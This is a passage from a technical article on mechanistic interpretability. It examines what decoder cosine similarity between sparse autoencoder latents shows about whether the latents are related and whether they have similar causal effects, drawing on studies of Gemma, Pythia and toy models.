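| Near-duplicates | Similar for both | Nearly complete | Usually high | The same kind of text |
| General and special case | Higher for the general latent | The rarer latent's firings lie within the other's | Varies | A category and a part of it |
| Live and dead latent | Zero for one | None | Not informative | None for the dead latent |

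It is best to check firing frequency first, because it affects how to interpret the other measurements. Two independent latents that each fire on 48.8% of tokens would fire together on about 24% of tokens, so if they never do, that is strong evidence of an axis. If each fires on only 0.35% of tokens, they would fire together about once in 80,000 tokens, so finding no shared firings in a small sample is almost no evidence of one.

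For opposed pairs, the most useful next step is to check the encoder cosine, which requires no text. A value near −1 supports the axis interpretation, while a value near 0 would mean the latents write opposite vectors in response to different properties. For aligned pairs, a low encoder cosine suggests different triggers but doesn't show whether they have anything in common. Finding out requires reading the activating texts, preferably for both latents together and from moderate as well as peak activations. For dense pairs, the passages should come from the same documents, because a contrast such as that between casino facts and the search for a buyer disappears when the passages come from different ones.

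## Related concepts with distant directions

Researchers sometimes take cosines near zero as evidence that latents are unrelated. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an average decoder cosine of 0.0408 and concludes that the directions are "structurally independent rather than redundant". Its SAE has 12,288 latents and was trained on 1,024-dimensional vectors for pieces of text. The cosines of random directions in that space would average 0, and their absolute values would average 0.025, so the SAE's directions overlap more than random ones. The average is also a poor measure of redundancy, because if every latent had ten neighbours with a cosine of 0.7, they would raise the average over all 75 million pairs by only 0.0006.

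Two latents with a decoder cosine near zero are not duplicates, because neither latent's direction can replace any part of the other's contribution to the reconstruction. They may still share a topic, fire on the same tokens, or represent a category and one of its members.

### Antonyms in two Gemma Scope dictionaries

The researchers who listed the most extreme pairs at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B were mainly interested in antonyms. At each layer, they searched the latents' explanations to find 20 pairs with opposite meanings, such as "happy" and "sad", and expected their directions to be opposed. If several latents had the same meaning, they calculated the cosine for every combination. They compared the results with 20 random pairs, using both encoder and decoder directions. A few antonym pairs had unusually large cosines, but the averages were close to those of the random pairs.

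Twenty pairs are enough to detect a large common shift in cosine but not a small one. If cosines between unrelated latents have a standard deviation of 0.045, as in the dictionary from Nanda's replication, the difference between two averages of 20 cosines has a standard error of 0.014. A shift of 0.09 in every antonym pair would have been clear, but a shift of 0.02 would have been too small to distinguish from random variation.

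Selecting latents by their explanations adds a second uncertainty, since an explanation may not reflect what a latent writes. The researchers' list of extreme pairs for layer 10 also seems to use explanations from layer 20. If the same mistake affected the antonyms, the layer-10 pairs would be effectively random, and their average similarity would be close to that of random pairs regardless of how similar antonym latents really are. The researchers used different latents at the two layers, which suggests that they searched each layer separately and may have avoided this mistake.

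The expectation itself is also doubtful. "Happy" and "sad" are opposites, but both are emotions. Suppose $t$ is a direction for the topic of emotion and $v$ an orthogonal direction for pleasantness, both of length 1. If the "happy" direction contains $\alpha t + \beta v$, the "sad" direction contains $\alpha t - \beta v$, and the rest of each is unrelated, their cosine is

$$\alpha^2 - \beta^2.$$

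Antonyms share a topic, which raises the cosine between their directions, but have opposite meanings, which lowers it. If the topic and the opposition have equal weight, the cosine is 0, even when the two directions consist of nothing else. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. A set of antonym pairs could therefore include many positive and negative cosines that cancel in the average. Comparing the squared cosines of antonyms with those of random pairs would detect this.

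Nearly opposite directions suit a quantity that takes one value at a time, like the axes that pairs of dense latents represent. But a text can mention both happiness and sadness. If their directions were exactly opposite, equal amounts of each would cancel, and the activation vector would be the same as if neither were present.

### A shared component too small to stand out

Related latents may share only a small part of their directions. For example, two latents that each have a weight of 0.3 on a shared component $g$, and are otherwise orthogonal, have a decoder cosine similarity of 0.09. The other 91% of each direction's squared length is unrelated to what they share.

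Whether a cosine of 0.09 is surprising depends on how one found the pair. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it is 4.3 standard deviations above zero, the average for uniformly random directions. If someone picked the two latents before looking at their directions, random directions would have a cosine that high only about once in 130,000 cases. But in a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, a latent's nearest neighbour would typically have a cosine of about 0.08. About one latent in eight would have a neighbour above 0.09, and the whole dictionary would contain about a thousand such pairs.

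Against a realistic baseline, the wider spread of cosine similarities in Nanda's dictionary, 0.09 is only two standard deviations from zero. A latent would have more than 300 unrelated neighbours at least that close, so a list of its nearest neighbours would almost never reveal the relation.

Averaging can recover the shared component if many latents have it. In a group of $m$ latents built like the two above, the average keeps the full 0.3 along $g$, while the other parts largely cancel out. Two separate groups of this size have averages with a cosine of

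$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.91/m}.$$

| Latents in each group | Cosine of a group's average with $g$ | Cosine between the two averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Averaging amplifies any component that the latents share, even one unrelated to their meaning. If every latent in a dictionary had a weight of 0.1 on a common direction, the averages of two unrelated groups of 100 latents would have a cosine of 0.50. One should therefore subtract the average direction of the whole dictionary first and compare the result with random groups of the same size. One should also choose the groups without looking at the cosines, because otherwise the result is circular.

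Another method projects out components that obscure the relation. If known directions unrelated to $g$, such as those for particular words, account for 64% of each latent's squared length, removing them and rescaling the rest to length 1 raises the cosine from 0.09 to 0.09/0.36 = 0.25.

In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for groups of four latents that form parallelograms, as the words "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are supposed to, so that the difference between the first two equals the difference between the last two. Such a relation can hold at any angle between the four directions. Their first search found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the activations of Gemma 2 2B for pairs of related words, and found that the parallelograms were usually far from exact. The parallelograms became much closer to exact when the researchers projected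 out distracting directions, such as one for word length.

### Attributes that a model has to read separately

Some related latents have distant directions because they often fire together. A French word for a woman, such as "reine" (queen), is both French and feminine, and a model may need to read each attribute without picking up the other. If the directions for these attributes overlapped, they would interfere when both are present. In tied SAEs, which have no other way to reduce this interference, training pushes the decoder directions of latents that fire together towards right angles. A low cosine in such an SAE may therefore result from a strong relation.

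In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start from a similar requirement, that adding a concept's direction to the language model's final activation vector should make the concept more likely in the next word without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it. For example, changing a word's gender should not change its language. They measure angles with an inner product chosen so that the directions for concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal.

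Even concepts that depend on each other may have nearly orthogonal directions if the model has enough dimensions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports simulations in which trained models with enough dimensions tended to give concepts nearly orthogonal directions, whether or not the concepts were statistically dependent. In a bag-of-words experiment by Prieto and colleagues, the directions for the months also became nearly orthogonal as the network grew. Prieto and colleagues call a property such as "this token is the word 'cat'" a presence-coding feature. A linear classifier can detect each such feature whatever the angles between them, so related features overlap only if the data and a shortage of dimensions make overlap useful.

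### One concept divided among several latents

An SAE may also split a concept across latents that fire in different contexts. If one latent fires on sadness in song lyrics and another on sadness in medical records, most of each decoder direction may represent the type of text. The latents would then fit the shared-component model, and their cosine similarity could be as low as 0.09 even if both had the explanation "sadness".

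Distance between the directions of related concepts matters when researchers compare dictionaries by decoder cosine, as in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, and count latents without a close counterpart as novel. A latent for sadness in medical records could be counted as novel even if the other dictionary already represents sadness.

Related latents can also have distant directions when they cover a curved representation. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes each of these latents as giving only a partial view of the curve. For example, if the twelve months lay evenly on a circle around the origin, neighbouring months would have a cosine similarity of 0.87, January and April would have 0, and January and July would have −1. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that the interesting finding about days and months in language models is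 that they lie in order on a circle, rather than that they all have high cosine similarity with each other.

The cosines between months can together reveal the calendar order even when each one is close to zero. Suppose the circle accounts for only 9% of each month's squared length and the remaining parts are orthogonal to one another. All cosines between different months then lie between −0.09 and 0.08. The twelve-by-twelve matrix of cosines has two eigenvalues of 1.45 and ten of 0.91, and the two larger ones correspond to the plane of the circle. The months appear in calendar order when projected onto that plane. A random circular arrangement would match the calendar about once in 20 million cases, so this would be strong evidence that the directions are related. Prieto and colleagues found such a circle in a bag-of-words network with 1,000 dimensions by plotting the month directions along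 their first two principal components, the directions in which they varied most.

### Orthogonality in concept hierarchies

In the account of Park and colleagues, a hierarchy of concepts produces right angles, but only between certain vectors. Let $a$ be the vector for a general concept, such as "animal", and $b$ the vector for a specific one, such as "bird". Adding $a$ to the activation vector should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over other animals. The part that distinguishes birds from other animals, $b - a$, must therefore be orthogonal to $a$:

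$$a \cdot (b - a) = 0.$$

It follows that $a \cdot b = \lVert a \rVert^2$, so the cosine between the general and the specific concept is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\lVert a \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert} = \frac{\lVert a \rVert}{\lVert b \rVert}.$$

The more the specific concept adds to the general one, the longer $b$ is and the lower the cosine between their directions. Two specific concepts under the same general one, such as "bird" and "mammal", share the component $a$. If the parts that distinguish them are orthogonal, the cosine between them is the product of their cosines with $a$.

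| Length of $b$ relative to $a$ | "Animal" and "bird" | "Bird" and "mammal" | "Animal" and what distinguishes birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |

Which column applies to an SAE depends on what its "bird" latent writes. If the "bird" latent writes all of $b$, as an absorbing latent does, its cosine with the "animal" latent is positive. If both latents fire on "owl" and the "bird" latent adds only $b - a$, their cosine is 0. Park and colleagues recommend the second kind of representation because its parts are easier to separate. In a dictionary that used only this kind, no category's latent would have a positive cosine with the latents for its subdivisions.

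They tested the theory on 593 noun concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each concept's vector from the unembedding vectors of its words in Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B. The cosine between $a$ and $b - a$ was close to 0 throughout. Intervening along the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06.

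Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, so a control test replaced the true parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines were then far from 0, as expected, because subtracting an unrelated vector of equal length from $b$ leaves a difference whose cosine with that vector is −0.71. A cosine near 0 therefore means that $b$ contains all of $a$, much more than two random vectors would share.

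The post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* objected that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. One reason is that every bird word is also an animal word, so the same words contribute to both estimates. If every word has a random vector and 50 of a category's 200 words belong to a subcategory, the category and subcategory averages have a cosine of √(50/200) = 0.5, and their difference is almost orthogonal to the category average. Park replied that the result holds when this overlap is broken. The researchers estimated each concept from its own random sample of 70% of the words. The cosines moved away from 0, to around −0.2, with shuffled word vectors, but stayed near 0 with the real ones.

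The pattern may not require any special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reproduced it with a model in which words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet. The right angles in that model were only approximate, even without noise. For a small hierarchy of organisms, they used a curve on which the inner product of two word vectors falls by about 71% with each step between the words in the hierarchy. The cosine is then 0.29 for "animal" and "bird", 0.08 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.007 for "bird" and "flower". The last two could easily be mistaken for chance, but the principal components of the seven words in the hierarchy still recover it. The first component has the same sign for all the words, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish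 and flowers from trees. In larger samples of WordNet hierarchies, both simple word embeddings and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the predicted components much better than shuffled ones did.

None of these experiments measured decoder directions, and the theory of Park and colleagues applies to angles measured after rescaling the space so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction. Without this step, the right angles disappeared. Rescaling can change a cosine substantially. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but dividing the first coordinate by 3 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also notes that the method covers only the unembedding layer and concepts that fit into one token, which excludes Babe Ruth as an example of a baseball player. Most SAEs work on earlier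 layers, where the right way to measure angles is unknown.

### Showing that distant latents are related

The simplest test of whether two latents are related is to run text through the model and count how often they fire together, since latents with orthogonal decoder directions can fire on exactly the same tokens. This count should be compared with counts for other pairs whose latents individually fire as often. A higher count would show that the two latents tend to occur together, though not that they mean similar things. For latents that rarely fire together, such as "happy" and "sad", a judge can compare the passages that activate them, as in the study of sharding. The judge should also see random pairs, because people and language models can find a connection between almost any two topics.

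Projections onto attributes can show a relation that the cosine between two concepts misses. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates directions for attributes and treats one concept as a subtype of another if it projects strongly onto the other's attributes. Measured against WordNet, this method's highest F1 score was 77.1 out of 100, for animals in a Llama model. A similar test for latents would use labelled activations to estimate directions for attributes such as "is an emotion". If "happy" and "sad" both had a weight of 0.3 on that direction, each weight would be 14 standard deviations above zero in Gemma's space, although the cosine between the two latents might be 0.

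A better version of the antonym experiment could use the same idea. Researchers would choose the pairs by reading the passages that activate each latent, before calculating any angles. They would then measure each latent's projection onto a topic direction and a contrast direction. Both latents in a pair should project positively onto the topic direction and with opposite signs onto the contrast direction. To test the average cosine as well, researchers could compare the antonym pairs with all the other pairs in the dictionary instead of 20 random ones. With a standard deviation of 0.045, about 40 antonym pairs would then give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.02.

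## Whether similar directions have similar effects

Two latents with similar decoder directions add similar vectors to the reconstruction. Researchers who trace a model's output back to individual latents often need the stronger conclusion that the two latents affect the output in similar ways. Whether they do depends on the model's later layers, which amplify some directions and are barely affected by others.

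### The angle after the later layers

Suvorikova and colleagues show how firing and direction combine to produce causal similarity. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $F$, the matrix that converts a small change in the activation vector into the resulting change in the output scores. If $J$ is the same on every token, ablating latent $j$ changes the output by approximately

$$\Delta_j(x) \approx -h_j(x)\,J d_j.$$

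Only $h_j(x)$ varies from token to token, so $Jd_j$ can be taken out of the averages in the formula for causal similarity:

$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k) \approx \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k) \cdot \frac{Jd_j \cdot Jd_k}{\lVert Jd_j\rVert\,\lVert Jd_k\rVert}.$$

The first factor is the activation similarity. The second is the downstream cosine, which is the cosine between the decoder directions after the later layers have transformed them. In the river and lake example, $J$ leaves every vector unchanged, so the downstream cosine equals the decoder cosine.

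The two factors match the two meanings of "similar effects" in that example. The downstream cosine measures whether two latents would have the same effect if they fired, and the product measures whether they have the same effect on the same text. The decoder cosine is in neither factor, and it equals the downstream cosine only if $J$ preserves the angle between the two directions.

A real model's Jacobian changes from token to token. The formula then no longer splits into two factors, but latents that never fire together still have a first-order causal similarity of zero. Curvature in $F$ adds an error, which Suvorikova and colleagues bound. If curvature accounts for at most 5% of each latent's total effect, the first-order value is within 0.2 of the true one. One has to check the curvature along the whole path from the original activation vector to the ablated one. For example, $F(z) = z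 + 5z^3$ has slope 1 and no curvature at zero, so the first-order estimate of the drop in output from a step from 0 to −1 is 1, but the actual drop is 6.

### Close directions with opposite effects

Suvorikova and colleagues also construct two latents that are almost parallel but have opposite effects. Let $u$ and $v$ be unit vectors at right angles, and let the decoder directions be

$$d_j = \frac{u + \epsilon v}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}}, \qquad d_k = \frac{u - \epsilon v}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}}.$$

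With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the decoder cosine is 0.99/1.01, or 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees. Suppose $u$ has no effect on the later layers but $v$ does, so that $Ju = 0$ and $Jv \neq 0$. Then $Jd_j$ is about $0.1\,Jv$ and $Jd_k$ is about $-0.1\,Jv$. The two latents therefore push the output in opposite directions, with a downstream cosine of −1, and the causal similarity is minus the activation similarity.

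The effects can differ even if the later layers respond somewhat to the shared component $u$. If their gain on $u$ is $g$ times their gain on $v$, and the two responses are orthogonal, the downstream cosine is $(g^2 - 0.01)/(g^2 + 0.01)$.

| Gain on the shared component relative to the difference | Downstream cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.03 | −0.83 |
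| 0 | −1 |

Two directions with a cosine of 0.98 still have similar effects if the later layers distort them moderately. Their effects become opposed only if those layers shrink the shared component, relative to the difference, by more than a factor of ten.

A cosine near zero is much less reliable as evidence that two latents have different effects. Suvorikova and colleagues give a converse case in which two orthogonal decoder directions have identical effects because the later layers respond only to their sum. For example, if the output depends only on $x_1 + x_2$, a latent that writes along the first axis changes it in the same way as one that writes along the second. The causal similarity then equals the activation similarity, although the decoder cosine is 0. Even if the later layers also respond to the difference between two orthogonal directions, but half as strongly as to their sum,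 the downstream cosine is 0.6.

These are worst cases, in which the gains happen to line up with one particular pair. For a typical pair, how far the similarity of effects departs from the decoder cosine depends on how unequal the model's gains are and where the decoder directions lie. For latents at the final layer, $J$ is approximately the unembedding matrix, so one can compute the gains from the weights. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports a condition number of about 160,000 for the Gemma 2 models. This is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that averages the products of unembedding vectors. Gains are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so a step in the most sensitive direction changes the scores about 400 times as much as an equal step in the least sensitive one.

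Acharya and colleagues also looked up the latents that responded most to 27 concepts, such as verb tense and gender, in public SAEs for Gemma and Llama. The decoder directions of these latents lay more in the less sensitive directions than random directions would. Much of a decoder direction's length may therefore have little direct effect on the next token, while a small part of it determines most of the effect. If so, two latents' decoder cosine can differ from their downstream cosine. However, the study did not measure pairs of latents, and its latents came from layers well before the last, so later layers can still transform the output of those layers.

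Latents can share a component that has no effect, because raising the scores of all tokens by the same amount leaves their probabilities unchanged. Suppose one latent changes the scores of three tokens by (1.1, 0.9, 1) and another by (0.9, 1.1, 1). These changes have a cosine of 0.99, but subtracting the average from each leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0). The first latent makes the first token more likely and the second less likely, and the other latent does the reverse. The average should therefore be subtracted from each latent's score changes before calculating causal similarity.

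### The inner product that cosine assumes

The ordinary cosine relies on the Euclidean inner product, which counts a step of length 1 as equally large in every direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training gives a language model no reason to respect this assumption. The model's probability for the next token $y$ depends on the inner product of the final activation vector $\lambda(x)$ with the token's unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. For any invertible matrix $A$, one can replace

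$$\gamma(y) \to A\,\gamma(y), \qquad \lambda(x) \to A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$$

without changing a single inner product, and therefore without changing any prediction. But the angles among the activation vectors do change, just as dividing one coordinate by 3 turned a cosine of 0.8 into 0 in the earlier example.

Park and colleagues therefore choose the inner product that they later used for concept hierarchies, in which concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions. They call such concepts causally separable. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, since a word cannot undergo both at once. To estimate this causal inner product, they assume that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, which leads to

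$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\gamma',$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, this is equivalent to multiplying each unembedding vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and then taking the ordinary inner product.

Decoder directions belong to the activation space, which has to change in the opposite way to keep the predictions the same. Multiplying unembedding vectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ means multiplying activation vectors by $\Sigma^{1/2}$. The corresponding inner product of two decoder directions is therefore

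$$d_j^{\top}\,\Sigma\, d_k,$$

with $\Sigma$ in place of its inverse. This has a simple interpretation at the final layer. A latent's logit weight for token $y$ is $\gamma(y) \cdot d_j$, so $d_j^{\top}\Sigma d_k$ is the covariance of the two latents' logit weights across the vocabulary. The causal version of the decoder cosine is then the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists of logit weights. It is also the downstream cosine with the average score subtracted, as in the three-token example.

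Critics dispute whether the causal inner product reveals anything about meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that random, untrained unembedding vectors show the same geometry as trained ones after this rescaling, so finding right angles does not show that the model learned them. Acharya and colleagues tested whether the rescaling helps transfer a concept's direction between languages. In 68 comparisons covering 17 models, it beat the unscaled method 50.3% of the time. A control with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors did so 51.0% of the time. The rescaling therefore failed to help with transfer, but this is not a clean test of the theory, because Acharya and colleagues applied the inverse matrix to differences between activation vectors, whereas Park and colleagues derive it for unembedding vectors.

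Neither objection affects the correlation of logit weights as a measure of similar effects. It compares how two final-layer latents change the next-token scores, whether or not separable concepts are orthogonal. Its main limitation is that it covers only direct effects. A latent in an earlier layer also acts through later layers, including by changing the information that attention moves from its token to others.

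How much a cosine tells us also depends on which activations the SAE was trained on. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve cosines. In an attention layer, a token's query vector and another token's key vector affect the output only through their inner product, so one can multiply all the keys by an invertible matrix and compensate in the queries without changing what the model computes. Cosines between the decoder directions of an SAE trained on keys would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets of weights. This particular change does not affect the residual stream, the running activation vector to which each layer adds its output and on which researchers train many SAEs.

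Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one trained set of weights are facts about the model people actually use, but they argue that any more general claim needs evidence that the angles are stable across training runs.

### What unit length does and does not fix

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, made a similar argument about recommender systems. These systems represent each user and each item by a vector, and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 changes the cosines between items but leaves all the predictions unchanged.

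Whether training allows this rescaling depends on the penalty. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. In one version of the model, one of these rescalings makes all the items orthogonal to each other, so the cosine similarity between any two different items is zero. If the penalty applies to the two matrices separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, and rotations do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Under the first penalty, three reasonable rescalings of the same solution produced very different similarities between items.

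Rescaling works differently in an SAE. One can double a latent's activation and halve the length of its decoder direction without changing the reconstruction. This does not change the direction's angle to any other, and requiring unit length prevents it. The coordinates of the decoder directions cannot be chosen freely, because the directions must reconstruct activation vectors that the language model has already fixed. Yao and colleagues show that if one stretches the activation space and adjusts the encoder and decoder to match, every latent keeps its activation, but the length of the reconstruction error changes unless the transformation preserves distances. An SAE trained on the stretched activations could therefore learn different latents.

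*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that Steck and colleagues' problem disappears if the embeddings have unit length throughout training, but that normalising them afterwards does not solve it. This is right when there are many embeddings in varied directions. Otherwise, rescaling the coordinates can change the cosines while keeping every length at 1. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5.

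Steck and colleagues' point that cos similarity depends on the choice of coordinates also applies to SAEs. Their user and item vectors correspond to a language model's final activation vectors and unembedding vectors, and rescaling a coordinate is a special case of the matrix $A$ above. Unit-length decoders do not remove this dependence, because it arises in the language model before anyone trains an SAE. Steck and colleagues also show that regularisation affects cosines, and L0 has a similar influence in SAEs. One of their remedies is to compare items by the model's predictions instead of their embeddings. The equivalent for latents is to compare their effects on the output.

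### Transitions that cosine misses

Researchers also use decoder cosine to trace how latents in one layer give rise to latents in the next. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested how many of these transitions decoder cosine finds in layer 8 of Pythia-160M, which adds the outputs of an attention block and a feedforward block to the residual stream. They trained three SAEs, each with 33,024 latents, 100 of them active per token. State latents come from the SAE trained on the residual stream before the layer, update latents from the one trained on the feedforward block's output, and target latents from the one trained on the residual stream after the layer.

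Droste and colleagues looked for triples in which a state latent and an update latent together predict a target latent better than either does alone. They obtained 199 million candidates from 20 million tokens and filtered them to 262,735. To test a triple, they took tokens on which both the state and the update latent were active, subtracted the update latent's contribution from the feedforward output, and ran the result through the target SAE's encoder. They counted the transition as strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations. This was true of 38,125 triples, or 14.5%.

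They then checked which strong transitions decoder cosine would have found.

| Decoder cosines in Pythia-160M | Triples | Strong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update–target at least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% of these triples are strong |
| Update–target at least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% of these triples are strong |
| State–target and update–target both below 0.7 | – | 33,550 | 88.0% of all strong triples |
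| State–target and update–target both below 0.4 | – | 23,677 | 62.1% of all strong triples |

The first row shows that a high cosine is a good sign of a strong effect. Only 13.8% of triples with an update–target cosine below 0.7 are strong, so strong effects are about five times as likely above that threshold. But the 2,254 strong triples above it are only 5.9% of all the strong ones, and including triples with a high state–target cosine raises this to only 12%. As a classifier, the update–target cosine therefore has high precision but very low recall, so listing only the high-cosine pairs would miss most of the effects.

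Part of the reason lies in how the ablation works. Removing an update latent with activation $h_u$ and decoder direction $d_u$ changes the target latent's reading, before the SAE selects the 100 largest, by exactly

$$-h_u\,(w_t \cdot d_u),$$

where $w_t$ is the target's encoder direction. The test therefore depends on the overlap between an encoder direction and a decoder direction, and the baseline compares two decoder directions. These agree only as far as the target's own encoder and decoder directions do. The encoder–decoder overlap is also available from the weights, and might find many of the transitions that decoder cosine misses. Droste and colleagues did not report it.

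Rare targets also reach the threshold for a strong effect more easily. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, a target that fires on one token in 1,000, always at strength 10, has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A change of 0.63, or 6% of its usual strength, then counts as strong. An update latent with activation 5 could cause that change with an overlap of only 0.13. Many low-cosine transitions may therefore be real but modest effects on rare latents.

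The state–target cosine is a weaker comparison because the ablation removes the update latent and leaves the state latent in place, so it does not test whether the state latent contributes to the target. In a separate experiment, Droste and colleagues ablated state latents and measured the effect on update latents. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% had an effect of at least two standard deviations, and the median effect was 40.6 standard deviations. The percentage would probably be lower for a random sample of pairs, but the results show that an update latent can depend heavily on a state latent, which the cosine between the update and target cannot reveal.

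The results for Gemma 3 4B were less one-sided. Droste and colleagues used public SAEs for layers 21 and 22 and tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples. They found 12,139 strong transitions, of which 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7 and 18.9% had both below 0.4. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines included 68.2% of the strong transitions. The 30,000 with the highest state–target cosines included 13.8%, hardly more than the 13% expected from a random 30,000.

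The Gemma percentages are hard to compare with those for Pythia because only the top-ranked triples were tested and because the models, layers and SAEs differ. Recall may be much better in some SAEs than in others. But in both models, a threshold of 0.7 misses more than half of the strong transitions found.

### Matched directions that never fire

A latent can also have a high cosine with a feature but no effect on it, because the latent does not fire. Bal examined this in a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two SAEs with 128 latents on the model, a good one with four latents active per input and a weaker one with 13, and matched each feature to the latent with the largest absolute decoder cosine. Bal then presented each feature alone, ablated the matched latent, and divided the drop in that feature's output by the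 average change in the other features' outputs.

In the good SAE, the median ratio was 169, so ablation affected the intended feature almost exclusively. In the weaker SAE, the median was zero. For 17 of its 22 features, the matched latent never fired in 500 inputs that contained the feature, so ablating it had no effect. Across both SAEs, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of the ratio was 0.657, so closer matches tended to have more specific effects, with large exceptions.

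The abstract describes 17 of the 22 features as having passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but only one of the 17 did, with a cosine of 0.92. For the other 16, even the nearest latent was not very close. Their failure shows that it is risky to accept the best match regardless of its cosine, but it is weaker evidence that high cosines are unreliable.

Bal then retrained both SAEs with a procedure that gives the same result every time. In the weaker SAE, 18 features passed the threshold, and three of them had matched latents that never fired. In the good SAE, all 22 features passed, and two had matched latents that never fired. The correlation was 0.859 in the good SAE and 0.471 in the weaker one, so cosine was less informative in the weaker SAE. The exact rates mean little with one training run per SAE, since retraining the weaker SAE cut the number of features whose matched latents never fired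 from 17 to three.

The inert matches in the second run had absolute cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998. In each, two features pointed in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent along their shared axis. That latent fired for one feature and could not fire for the other. The matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so it paired the latent with both features. With the sign included, the latent's cosine with the second feature would have been close to −1, and nobody would have mistaken the latent for a detector of that feature.

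Such a latent's direction can still be useful for steering a model. When Bal pushed the activation along the negative of one latent's decoder direction, the output for the opposite feature rose 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average, although ablating the latent had no effect on that feature. This example shows the difference between the two factors in causal similarity. The direction has a strong effect on the output, but the latent never contributes it when the feature is present, so the latent's activation would be no use for monitoring the feature.

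Bal also applied the audit to a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. There were no known features to match, so Bal estimated each concept's direction from eight prompts about it and eight others, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and the latent for one of them never fired. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which may reflect something common to the prompts. Among the seven that passed, ablation changed the scores of the concept's own words a median of 1.6 times as much as the scores of other concepts' words. The 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 5.3, so the sample is too small to show whether the matched latents had specific effects.
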